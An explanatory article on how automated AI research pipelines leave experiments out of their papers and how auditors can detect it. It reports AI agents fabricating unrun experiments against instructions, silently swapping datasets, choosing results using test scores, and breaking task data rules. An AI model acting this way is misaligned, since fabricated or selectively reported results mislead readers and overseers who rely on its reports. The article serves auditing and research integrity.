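# Detecting Unreported Experiments and Abandoned Branches in Automated AI Research

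## What counts as an unreported experiment or an abandoned branch?

An automated research pipeline is software in which AI agents carry out a research project and write the paper about it. The agents are programs built around a large language model, and they can write code, run commands and read the output. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call a system an autonomous research agent when it, rather than a human, selects the next action in at least one stage of the research. Some systems only propose ideas, while others go from idea to manuscript, mostly in machine learning, where an experiment means training or testing a model.

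These pipelines usually run far more experiments than their papers mention. Much of what the papers omit would not interest a reader, but some of it would change the reader's mind about the paper.

### The pipeline and its files

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, divide automated research into hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. A person starts the process with a prompt that describes the task, such as raising accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of problems with known answers). The agent proposes ideas, picks one and plans which experiments to run, which existing methods to compare against and what would count as success. It then writes the code, runs it, reads the output, fixes what broke and runs it again. Somewhere in this loop, the system selects which attempt to develop further and which results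 to include in the paper. It then drafts the manuscript, and in some systems another model reviews the draft and requests changes.

Each stage can leave files behind. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a protocol under which a pipeline keeps nearly all of them: ranked ideas and plans; the experiments' code, printed output, error messages, metrics, plots and failure states; and candidate manuscripts and reviewers' objections. Other systems keep less. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmark submissions that contained the paper's source, code, configuration files, logs and every result file the agent wrote, but only some included a history of the agent's interactions.

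A *run* is one execution of an experiment with a fixed code version, configuration, dataset and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices). Changing any of these makes a new run, so comparing two methods over five seeds takes ten runs. The *write-up* is the paper or report that the pipeline delivers to readers. A *claim* is a statement in the write-up that relies on one or more runs for support, such as a number in a table. An average over five seeds, for example, relies on five runs.

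The *trace* is the time-ordered record of what the agent did: prompts, replies, tool calls, commands and outputs. The *full record* consists of the trace, the write-up, the code and all result files. *Provenance* is the recorded chain from a claim back to the run, code and data that produced it.

An *unreported experiment* is a run that no claim or disclosure in the write-up refers to. A brief disclosure is enough. The sentence "we tried forty configurations and report the best" covers all forty runs, even though the paper gives a result for only one. An *abandoned branch* is a line of connected runs that the pipeline stopped pursuing and left out of the write-up. If the paper mentions the failed line of work, even in one sentence of an appendix, it has reported a negative result and the branch does not count as abandoned in this sense.

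### Matching runs to claims

Suppose a pipeline tests a new way of training an image classifier, and its paper gives an accuracy of 81%. An auditor with the full record can try to match every claim to a run and every run to a claim. This matching has four possible outcomes.

| Is there a run? | Is there a claim? | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, and it describes that run | Supported claim | The result file for the described run holds 0.8103 |
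| No | Yes | Fabrication | No run ever produced 81% |
| Yes | Yes, but it describes a different run, metric or dataset | Misattribution | The 81% comes from an easier dataset than the one the paper names |
| Yes | No | Unreported experiment | A second seed gave 74%, and the paper does not mention it |

Each kind occurs in real submissions. One paper in the set that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined gives the half-chain entropy, a physical quantity, as 0.8749 bits, and an output file records 0.87487 under the same name, so the claim is supported. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes fabrication. Several of the system's papers included auxiliary experiments that nobody had run, although the developers had explicitly told the writing agent not to include nonexistent results. The invented experiments were often in the analysis sections and in ablations (tests that remove one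 component to see what it contributed), which reviewers are less likely to check than the main results.

Misattribution is harder to see because the reported number does appear in the agent's files. Another submission in *Beyond fabrication* reports a score of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the files, and the closest match is a configuration setting. Human annotators judged that it never appears as the encoder's score.

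A paper can also be wrong about which data was used. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory, an open-source pipeline, a classification task in which they had secretly flipped 30% of the test labels, so that accuracy should peak near 70%. In two projects, the system changed the dataset and did not disclose this in the paper. One project reported 71% accuracy, and its code showed that the system had used only a subset of the benchmark. In the other, the system had built its own synthetic dataset, with faster training or prototyping given as the reason in the log.

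The table assumes a complete record, which auditors rarely have. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues could not find a number in the files, they labelled it "not found" rather than fabricated, since an agent may compute a value and never save it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, where a missing record leaves a claim unverifiable but does not by itself establish a mismatch.

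To find unreported experiments, an auditor has to start from the list of runs and check which ones the paper never mentions. For the other cases, the auditor can start from the paper and trace each number to its source, which will reveal fabrications and misattributions if the files are good enough. This will not reveal the unreported 74%, because a paper can omit the run that contradicts its numbers even when every number it prints is fully traceable.

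### When an omitted run matters

Most pipelines leave out runs for mundane reasons. The program may have crashed on a missing file. The run may have been a smoke test, a very short run on a handful of examples to check that the code starts. Or the agent may have been debugging, and the output was meaningless because a label column had shifted by one. Listing all these runs would make a paper worse, so a high count of unreported runs is weak evidence of anything.

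An omission matters when either the missing run tested the same hypothesis as a reported run and came out differently, like the second seed above, or its result influenced what the paper reports. *Selective reporting* means choosing what to report based on the results, without saying so.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarise a case from InnovationEval, another 2026 evaluation of research agents. The agents executed many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Each omitted run had tested the same thing as the reported one, and the agents left it out because it scored lower.

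This kind of selection can make the reported number itself wrong. Machine-learning researchers hold back a test set, which is data they don't use until the final evaluation. If a pipeline scores many candidates on the test set and then reports the winner, part of the winning score is due to luck. *Post-hoc selection bias* is the error in a reported result that comes from choosing it after seeing test results. It can be present even if the agent followed all its instructions, because the selection may be built into the pipeline.

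It is not always clear whether a run belongs in one of the innocent categories. A crash caused by a misspelled path is uninformative, but if the new method ran out of memory on every large dataset and the paper presents only the small ones, the crashes are a finding about the method. Smoke tests can be hard to classify too, as pilot studies are in psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) lists, among the freedoms researchers have, deciding afterwards whether early data belonged to the pilot or to the experiment proper. An agent can likewise promote a quick trial to a main result when the score is good and file it under debugging when the score is bad. A log label such as "test_run_3" is not enough to tell which of these happened.

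A paper can also report selectively even when it includes every run. If one run yields two equally valid metrics and the paper gives only the more favorable one, counting unreported runs will not detect the omission.

### Evidence and influence

The two situations in which an omission matters involve different relations between a run and a claim. A run is *evidence* for or against a claim if learning its result would give someone reason to be more or less confident in the claim. A run *influenced* a claim if a different result would have changed what the paper said.

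In the image classifier example, the agent first tries a new learning-rate schedule, sees no gain, and turns to a method for augmenting the training images, which works and becomes the subject of the paper. The failed schedule runs influenced the paper's claim by leading the agent to augmentation, but they are not evidence about whether augmentation raises accuracy. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes a pipeline that works this way by design, with null results sending the agent back to form a new idea. If the agent runs the augmentation method once more after drafting the paper, gets 74%, and leaves the text alone, that run is strong evidence against the claim even though it had no influence on it.

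An unreported run often both influences what the paper reports and helps readers judge the result. If an agent scores five augmentation variants on the same test set and reports only the best, the other four runs helped determine which variant the paper is about. They also show how much scores vary between near-identical methods, which a reader needs to know to judge the best variant's margin.

Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, argue that records should distinguish what a statement was derived from and what supports it. A generated sentence can descend from an earlier draft without being supported by the data it mentions, and a single generic "depends on" link would hide the difference. Their list of questions an audit should be able to answer has separate entries for what supports a claim and what the system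 discarded.

Letting results influence the plan is a normal part of research, not misconduct. Wang and colleagues do not count a revised design as a fault if someone documented the revision and updated the method description and the conclusion to match. Omitting a run that only influenced the topic deprives the reader of different information than omitting contrary evidence does. The reader does not learn that the learning-rate schedule failed or how many ideas came before the one that worked, but the claim about augmentation may still be sound. Influence is also harder to establish, because it depends on what the agent would have done otherwise, whereas an auditor can read a contrary result directly from a file.

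### The same problem among human researchers

Scientists worried about unreported results long before AI systems wrote papers. Robert Rosenthal gave the problem its usual name in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). Nobody can tell how many studies researchers in a field have conducted but never reported. On the extreme view Rosenthal describes, journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers.

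Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons pointed out in *P-Curve* (2014) that instead of filing away a whole study, a researcher can file away only the analyses that failed and publish the rest. They call this *p-hacking*, after the p value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. The practice is older than the term, and *Problems in using p-curve analysis* traces a description of it to 1956. P-hacking does not require bad intent. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity about the right analysis, together with a wish for a significant result. One of their remedies is to require authors to report all experimental conditions, including failed manipulations.

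A hypothesis, like an analysis, can change after the results are known. *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) coined the term, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* distinguishes several forms, including failing to report hypotheses that the researcher held in advance but the results did not support, which is close to an abandoned branch. Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. *The Costs of HARKing* argues that the claimed harms are misconceived, wrongly attributed to HARKing or unsupported by evidence, or that the claims overlook peer review and public access to materials and data. The argument about public access is weaker for a pipeline whose operators release only the paper.

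Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe a subtler case, in which the researcher has no unreported analyses. Write *T*(*y*; *φ*) for a statistical test on data *y* with analysis choices *φ*, such as which observations to exclude. In a preregistered study, the researcher fixes *φ* before seeing the data. In what they call fishing, the researcher computes *T*(*y*; *φ*ⱼ) for many different choices and reports the best result. In the forking-paths case, the researcher performs only one test, *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)), but the choices depend on the data, and different data would have led to a different test.

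Their example is a study of how Democrats and Republicans perform on a mathematics problem set in the context of either health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, as would one found only among women. If a researcher looks at the data and then tests the men, the p value can't be taken at face value, even though the researcher has hidden nothing. The same is true of an agent that inspects its data and then writes a single analysis script. Its log will show one run and no omissions, so the number of unreported runs is at best a lower limit on how much freedom the agent had.

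### What automation changes

Runs have become easy to start and numerous. An agent can try again by editing a configuration file, whereas a psychologist must recruit more participants. Luo and colleagues expect this to increase the danger of post-hoc selection, because an AI system can quickly go through many candidates and keep the most favourable. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 24,008 attempts by 21 models at RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks in machine learning. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the money spent and 59.2% of the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). An attempt here is an agent's whole effort at a task and may contain many individual runs. The tasks did not ask for papers, so the figures measure how much work was discarded, not how often work was left out of a report.

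The other change helps the auditor. Human researchers forget their dead ends or never write them down. Liu and colleagues call agent research "born digital" because its instructions, intermediate results and abandoned directions already exist as text that a machine can search. Rosenthal could only estimate what was in researchers' file drawers, but an auditor can in principle read an agent's abandoned work.

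Whether outsiders can identify unreported experiments and abandoned branches depends on what the operators keep and publish. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that would let a reader reproduce a run. Even a complete trace may be hard to use. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes a research system with built-in audit agents, mentions evidence that survived in the trace but was scattered across separate experiments, with no single record linking it. No protocol can restore an event that the system never recorded, as Luo states for XScientist.

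## How does an automated pipeline come to leave experiments out?

In many pipelines, the agent that writes the paper did not run the experiments. Other components first rank the results, drop some and condense the rest, so a run can be missing from the paper because the writing agent never received it. Published designs differ in where they drop runs and in how much of the dropped work they keep on disk.

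### The search tree of The AI Scientist v2

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a machine-learning workshop. The system starts with a written research idea and searches for good experiments by growing a tree in which each *node* is one attempt at an experiment. A node holds the plan, script, running time, metrics, plots, any error message, and comments from the models that reviewed the output.

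To create a node, a language model writes a plan and code, and the system runs the code immediately. If the program crashes, the system marks the node as *buggy*. If it finishes, the system plots the saved results and shows the plots to a vision-language model. If that model flags a problem, such as a missing legend, the system also marks the node as buggy. Buggy nodes can therefore be either crashed programs or completed experiments whose numbers may be good. An auditor who skips them as debugging could miss real results.

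The system then picks several nodes to expand in parallel. Each gets a child that tries to repair it if it is buggy or improve on it if it works. A language model chooses which working nodes to develop, based on their metrics, training curves and the quality of their plots. The process continues through four stages.

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when | Node limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version of the idea working | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
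| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Find good settings, such as the learning rate | Training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Test what each component contributes | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

After each stage, a language model selects the best node, which becomes the starting point for the next stage. In the first stage, this can leave 20 nodes behind. The system also reruns the selected node with different random seeds to calculate a mean and standard deviation for the paper. The standard deviation measures how much that node's score varies by seed, but neither figure includes the rejected nodes' results.

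The writing agent's prompt contains the research idea, three summaries (of the baseline, the main research and the ablations), the script that draws the final figures, and the figures' file names and descriptions, but not the tree. The prompt forbids inventing "any results not in the logs", although the logs are not among the agent's inputs. In a later round, the agent has to check whether the draft includes all relevant details from the summaries. A draft can pass this check and still lack every experiment that the summaries omit. *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, codepointer's walk-through of the code, describes four defences in the system, all against hallucination (made-up content).

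The writing agent can also drop results it has received. The workshop papers had a four-page limit, and one prompt instructs the agent to remove uninformative figures entirely and to "be more aggressive with figure selection" if the draft is too long. Other instructions encourage the agent to include results. It gets a list of unused figures that it could put in the appendix, and because the workshop's theme was negative results, the prompt describes inconclusive findings as valid contributions. The accepted paper reported that its method failed to help.

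People also made selections outside the software. The team generated about forty ideas, chose three, ran the whole pipeline several times on each with different seeds, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Their paper discloses this and explains that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would. But each manuscript came from a single autonomous run with no record of the other runs, so the manuscript could not have mentioned them.

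The accepted paper also shows how hard it is to interpret a missing experiment. The original idea included tests on SCAN and COGS, two benchmarks of whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and on machine translation and semantic parsing. The paper reports only experiments on synthetic arithmetic expressions. Even a reader who knows the plan cannot tell from the paper whether the system tried the other tests and failed or never started them. The tree would help, since its nodes keep their code and errors, and the team has released the experiment data.

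### Scoring and replacement in Agent Laboratory

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Laboratory*, describe a pipeline whose agents have roles such as PhD student, postdoc, professor and engineer. A module called mle-solver runs the experiments in a loop:

1. It draws a program at random from a pool of the highest-scoring programs so far, and either edits some lines or writes a new file.
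2. It runs the program. If the program fails, it attempts up to three repairs before moving on to a different change.
3. If the program works, a language model reads the plan, the code and the output, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well they match the plan's goals.
4. The solver writes a reflection on how to fix the error or raise the score.
5. It makes several changes in parallel, and the best of them replaces the lowest-scoring program in the pool.

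Once a program leaves the pool, the solver no longer builds on it. A reflection may preserve a lesson from it, but reflections are meant to raise the next score, which requires less detail than a reader would need to judge the failed experiment. The score is also a judgement of how well the work matches the plan. If the plan was to beat a published accuracy, a sound experiment that falls short can lose its place in the pool to one that succeeded by luck.

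The solver has usually trained and tested the model before scoring, so the score can reflect test results. Luo and colleagues found in an experiment that these results do influence which candidate the system selects. Test results can also influence selection in The AI Scientist v2, although it compares the candidates as a set and picks one without scoring each separately.

The next filter is the interpretation of the results. The PhD and postdoc agents discuss what the solver found, and once they agree on an interpretation that "could contribute to a compelling academic paper", the postdoc agent submits it as the basis for the report. A compelling interpretation isn't necessarily the one the runs best support. Mixed results may be hard to make compelling, which gives the agents a reason to focus on the results that fit a clear account.

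Three reviewer agents then grade the report on criteria such as originality, quality, clarity and significance. After reading the reviews, the PhD agent can finish the project or return to planning, experiments or interpretation. If it goes back, new results can replace those in the first draft, and that draft then becomes discarded work too.

When the pipeline finishes, the user receives a report and a code repository, neither of which is a history of the search. The repository can contain the final program without the programs it replaced. For their selection experiment, Luo and colleagues required both systems to keep a version-controlled log of every trial, with its plan, code and metrics. Without such a log, an auditor may be able to rerun the selected program but will not know which alternatives it was chosen over.

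### Loops that keep or revert

A simpler design keeps a change to the code if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. One example is autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV named the pattern "the Karpathy Loop" and identified three components: one file the agent may modify, one metric to optimise, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

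In the lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, the agent edits a training script and saves the change as a commit in git, a version-control system that stores successive states of a project. It trains a model for five minutes and checks the validation score, which measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. Then it adds a row to a results table, even if the run crashed. If the score improved, the agent keeps the commit. If not, it resets the project to the last state it kept.

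As dgallitelli notes in a tutorial on the pattern, the results table covers every experiment, whether it passed or failed, so an auditor can count the runs and read their scores. The reset removes the failed code from the branch's history. Most of the output is lost too, because the tutorial's command overwrites the same output file on each run. For a failed run, the auditor may have only a score and no way to check whether the idea was bad or the agent implemented it incorrectly.

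Because only successful changes remain on the branch, its history looks like an unbroken series of improvements. An agent that writes a paper from the branch alone would have no failures to report, though it could learn how many there were from the results table.

### Memory limits and long runs

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project exceeds this limit. Some agent software then uses *compaction*, replacing earlier parts of the session with a summary. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which this happened four times. A single agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about nine and a half hours on a mathematical question about attention heads, the components a language model uses to relate words to one another. It explored thirteen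 families of approaches.

Compaction removes material from the agent's context but not necessarily from the log. In this case the platform kept the prompts, messages and tool calls, and the agent maintained a separate file listing each approach and its status. An agent that writes its report at the end of a long session works from the latest summary and any files it reopens. If an early result is in neither, the agent will leave it out without deciding to.

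Systems that work across several sessions can also lose track of results when they restart. *Épi* (Huang, Xu et al., 2026) describes an agent that ends a session by recording its findings and writing a handover note. The next session starts from selected memory records and can open the files they refer to, but does not replay the full history. A result left out of the notes may still be on disk, but nothing directs the new session to it.

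Omissions from an agent's memory can also change which experiments it runs next. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, gave agents three new problems in simulating interacting waves. Agents without records of earlier work solved none, those with records of earlier successes solved one, and those with records of earlier failures solved all three. Three problems are too few for a firm comparison, but the results illustrate how a memory that retains only successes could lead an agent to repeat approaches that have already failed.

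In Wang's system, a separate agent called the curator writes the failure records from the files that a finished attempt left behind. This keeps the failed agent's own account of a near miss out of the record. The curator also combines related failures. On one task, an agent tried three variants of a neural network, with different batch sizes and depths, and all three ran out of time. The curator treated them as one failed route and recommended linear regression, which needs much less computation and worked. This helped the next agent, but an auditor who counted records would find one failure instead of three.

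Even a complete log may be too long to review. The record that Viswanathan and colleagues published contains 949 tool calls, including 387 shell commands and 307 file edits. They sorted the shell commands by purpose but left 14 unclassified rather than guess. The log also includes long stretches of monitoring stalled searches, a wrong explanation that the agent repeated before correcting it, and a new bound that it withdrew because an existing one was stronger. The team write that determining which approaches advanced, failed or were abandoned takes substantial review. A reviewer with only an afternoon could therefore miss much of the work.

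The discarded approaches do not weaken the theorems in this case. The proof checker Lean verified their proofs, and a proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it. But someone who wants to know how reliably an agent can find such proofs would need to see the other runs. The paper briefly mentions an earlier run that had already obtained the results, preliminary runs that stopped too soon, and bounds that the agent found but the paper does not include. The omitted work is therefore not unreported in the sense used here.

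### Designs that keep rejected work

In The AI Scientist v2, an abandoned branch is a part of the tree that stopped growing, and an auditor has to reconstruct the reason from scores and comments. Wang's simulation study used a log that records abandonment explicitly. The log is append-only, so agents add entries but do not change old ones. Each entry is a question, experiment, finding or decision. After a finding, the agent records a decision to retry, change the method, narrow the claim, abandon the route or stop. An auditor can therefore look up the findings that led to an "abandon route" entry.

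Some runs can still be left out of the total, because a rerun that fixes a typing error or an undefined variable does not count as a new round if it tests the same design. This rule is reasonable for a system that limits each agent to three rounds, but the "bug fix" label is as easy to abuse as "smoke test".

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCast*, go further in taking such decisions away from the language model. EvoCast develops models that forecast time series, such as energy demand. Language-model agents propose changes and write the code, while ordinary programs with fixed rules evaluate each candidate and decide whether it replaces the current best model. Every round ends in one of four outcomes:

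- *Accepted*: the candidate beats the current best under a fixed rule that requires several seeds.
- *Rejected*: the candidate produces a valid score but no improvement.
- *Unstable*: the candidate improves in a single run but fails the test across seeds.
- *Failed*: the system cannot build the candidate or cannot obtain a valid result from it.

EvoCast records each round's outcome in its history, including why a round failed or what gain did not hold up. Rounds with unstable gains are especially useful to an auditor, because another pipeline could have reported the same single-run gain as a success. When the budget runs out, EvoCast freezes the accepted rounds, negative results, decisions and failure records along with the final model. The agent that writes the report reads only this frozen material.

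The rejected work therefore reaches the writing agent, which could still leave it out of the report. Xu and colleagues evaluate how well EvoCast implements ideas, how accurate its forecasts are and whether the division of authority helps. Their research questions do not include how completely the reports cover the negative results.

Épi uses version control, as autoresearch does, but keeps its failures. Each approach has its own branch with an implementation, tests and notes. When the agent abandons a branch, it records why and keeps the code, so that it or a researcher can return to it later. Many of Épi's results are easy to check without this history. One packs 34 regular pentagons into a slightly smaller triangle than the previous record, and anyone with the coordinates can verify that they fit. An accuracy score from a machine-learning experiment can't be checked this way, so the history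 matters more there.

### Omission by design and omission by choice

An omission is *by design* if the architecture never gives the result to the writing agent, and *by choice* if the agent has the result and leaves it out. The two need different remedies, because training the writing agent to be more candid will not help if it never receives the failed runs, and an agent that discards results it already has will not be fixed by sending it more data.

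The most direct evidence of where a result was lost is the writing agent's prompt and the list of files it opened. If the result is in neither the prompt nor those files, it was lost before the writing stage. Otherwise, the agent either chose to omit it or overlooked it, which can happen when the prompt is long.

Many of the filters before the writing stage are also language models, so the pipeline's design is not always the only cause of a loss there. The AI Scientist v2 requires summaries by design, but a model selects what goes into them. To locate an omission, an auditor has to compare what each component received with what it passed on. In five AI Scientist v2 projects, Luo and colleagues found dataset changes like those in Agent Laboratory, and the papers did not always disclose them. The code shows what data the system used, but only the writing agent's inputs could show whether that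 agent had received this information.

A deliberate omission is selective reporting only if the results influenced the choice. Checking whether the choice came before the results can help to settle this. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy metrics and corrupted the test labels so that one or the other would look worse. When the prompt listed a particular metric first, the system used only that metric in all 20 projects, including the ten in which it was less favourable. The traces showed that the system chose the metric while planning, before it had any results.

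With the order reversed, 17 of 20 projects reported both metrics. The other three reported only the metric that the corrupted labels favoured. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, and Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but an auditor would want to see when the agent chose its metric in those three.

Where timing is inconclusive, an auditor could test the writing agent by giving it two versions of the same materials that differ only in whether a particular result is favourable. If the agent repeatedly includes the result when it is favourable and omits it when it is not, the agent is choosing what to report based on how favourable it is. The auditor would need the original prompts, a working copy of the model, and enough repetitions to distinguish a consistent preference from ordinary variation between drafts.

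## How can a discarded branch change the reported result?

A run can affect a paper's results even if the paper includes none of the run's numbers. In the simplest case, an agent tries many variants and reports the best. An agent can also keep adjusting its method in response to test scores, reuse code or thresholds from a branch it has dropped, put more work into its own method than into the baseline, or change the research question after an experiment fails.

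### Choosing the best of many runs

Suppose an agent tries ten ways of augmenting the training images for a classifier, and all ten have the same true accuracy, 80%. Their measured scores will still differ, because the test set is finite and each training run starts from a different seed. Assume this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation *s* and independent between runs. A variant that the agent picked in advance will score 80% on average. The best of the ten will average about 1.54*s* more than that, because the agent picked the variant whose noise raised its score the most.

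| Variants tried | Average excess of the best score over the truth | Average best score if the truth is 80% and *s* is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16*s* | 81.2% |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 81.5% |
| 20 | 1.87*s* | 81.9% |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 82.5% |

If the baseline's true accuracy is also 80% and the agent runs it once, a paper based on the best of ten variants will on average report a 1.5-point improvement that does not exist. Ten runs produce more than half as much inflation as a hundred, so even a modest search can mislead.

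Significance tests have the same problem. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect where there is none. If an agent runs twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only the successful test, readers cannot correct for the other nineteen because they don't know about them.

The figures in the table are for variants of equal quality, so the winner's whole lead is luck. Usually some variants really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard result for this case. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of *τ*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²). With *τ* and *s* both at 1 point, the best of ten will score about 2.2 points above the average, and half of that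 is real. The overstatement is then 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 when the variants are equal.

Scoring every variant on the same test examples also reduces the bias. An easy test set raises all the scores, so it doesn't help any one variant come out on top. Only the noise that differs between variants counts towards *s*. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in Orcetra, their automated search program for prediction models. Orcetra scored dozens of candidates on the test set and reported the highest score. The resulting bias reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of what a common formula predicts from the noise in a single score. The formula's estimate is somewhat too high even for independent scores (2.7*s* for 40 candidates, where the exact value is 2.2*s*), but Zhang and Zhao attribute the gap mainly to the shared test examples.

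### Selecting on validation data

The usual protection is to choose between variants on a separate validation set, then run only the chosen variant on the test set, once. Here are invented scores for five variants that all have a true accuracy of 80%.

| Variant | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| B | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| C | 80.3% | 78.8% |
| D | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| E | 80.6% | 80.1% |

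An agent that selects on test scores will report D, at 81.3%. An agent that selects on validation scores will pick B, test only that, and report 79.7%. Both numbers contain noise, but only the first procedure tends to overstate the result. B won because it was lucky on the validation images, and that luck does not carry over to the test images.

Variant *j* has validation score *V*ⱼ = *μ* + *d*ⱼ and test score *T*ⱼ = *μ* + *e*ⱼ, where *μ* is the true accuracy and *d*ⱼ and *e*ⱼ are independent noise. Which variant wins on validation data depends only on the *d*ⱼ, so the winner's test score is *μ* on average. The highest test score is on average *μ* plus the excess in the first table.

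This works only if the agent accepts the result. If it rejects the 79.7% and tries another variant, it is using the test set for selection too. The paper also can't report B's validation score of 81.1% as the result, because that score is inflated in the same way as D's test score.

Validation data does not remove luck from the random seed, either. If B's seed happened to produce an unusually good model, that model will do well on both the validation and test sets. Its test score will be a fair estimate for that model but too high for the training method, which will usually produce a worse one. To support a claim about the method, the agent would have to retrain the winner with new seeds.

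### The inversion experiment

The selectors in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 have access to test scores, and Luo and colleagues tested how much these scores affect which candidate the selectors choose. From each of 20 projects on an invented classification task, the researchers took five candidates, each with its plan, code and results. The five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance, from candidate 1 (best) to candidate 5 (worst).

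They then made a second version of each set, reversing the test scores and changing nothing else. Candidate 1 still had the best training and validation scores but now had the worst test score, while candidate 5 had the best test score and the worst training and validation scores. For each project, they gave each version ten times to the component that decides which candidate the system will develop or report, for a total of 200 trials per condition. A selector that ignored test scores would choose in the same way in both conditions.

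| Candidate, by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both selectors responded to the test scores, though The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. It never chose candidate 5 in the original condition, but chose it in almost half the trials when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory still chose candidate 1 most often, but by a smaller margin. The AI Scientist v2 may have responded more strongly because it receives all five candidates at once, which makes the highest test score easy to spot.

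Luo and colleagues' significance tests treat all the trials as independent, although each project contributed ten trials per condition with the same five candidates. The shifts are so large that this probably doesn't affect the conclusion. Why the selectors changed their choices is less clear. A selector might reasonably reject a candidate with excellent validation scores and a poor test score because it looks overfitted. Whatever the reason, the system has used the test set to choose what to report.

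The experiment tests the selector and does not measure how inflated the numbers in finished papers are. In an ordinary project, validation and test scores mostly rise and fall together, so a selector that sees test scores will often pick the same candidate as one that does not. The inflation depends on how many candidates there were and how noisy their scores were. Readers are unlikely to notice the inflation. When Luo and colleagues gave an auditing model only the papers, it detected this kind of selection barely better than chance.

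### How much identical runs differ

The arithmetic depends on *s*, which for research agents includes the agent's own variability as well as noise from seeds and test data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured this variation by giving agents the same task many times. Each agent received a working program that predicted which flights would leave late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. The program was scored by its AUC on a million flights that the agents never saw. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

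Researchers tested six pairings of an agent program with a language model, running each pairing 52 times. The median standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that shared a language model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws. A paper that compares agents on three runs each could easily get the order wrong even if it reports every run, and an agent could produce almost any order by choosing which three runs to report.

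With a million test flights, scoring noise was only about 0.0005, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the programs that the agents wrote. Keeping the best run was therefore useful to someone who needs a flight model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka chose the best of ten runs on separate evaluation data, and the chosen program's median score on the unseen flights was 0.0136 higher than a single run's, slightly less than the 0.016 that the formula for ten variants gives. But a paper that presents the best of ten as what the agent achieves would mislead readers, because a single run typically scores 0.0136 lower.

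Even this real gain was partly specific to 2006, the year that both the evaluation data and the unseen flights came from. On flights from 2007, the programs kept about a third of their improvement over the starting code, and the benefit of taking the best of three runs fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Strictly separating validation and test data can't reveal this if both come from the same period.

Selection can also favour mistakes and rule-breaking. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, either by training on the labelled evaluation data or by computing features from the batch of flights they were scoring. The comparisons above exclude these runs. They included the seven highest scores in the study, so an agent that kept the top run without checking it would have kept an invalid one. Without them, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. All these results come from one prediction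 task, and the size of the effects may be quite different on other tasks.

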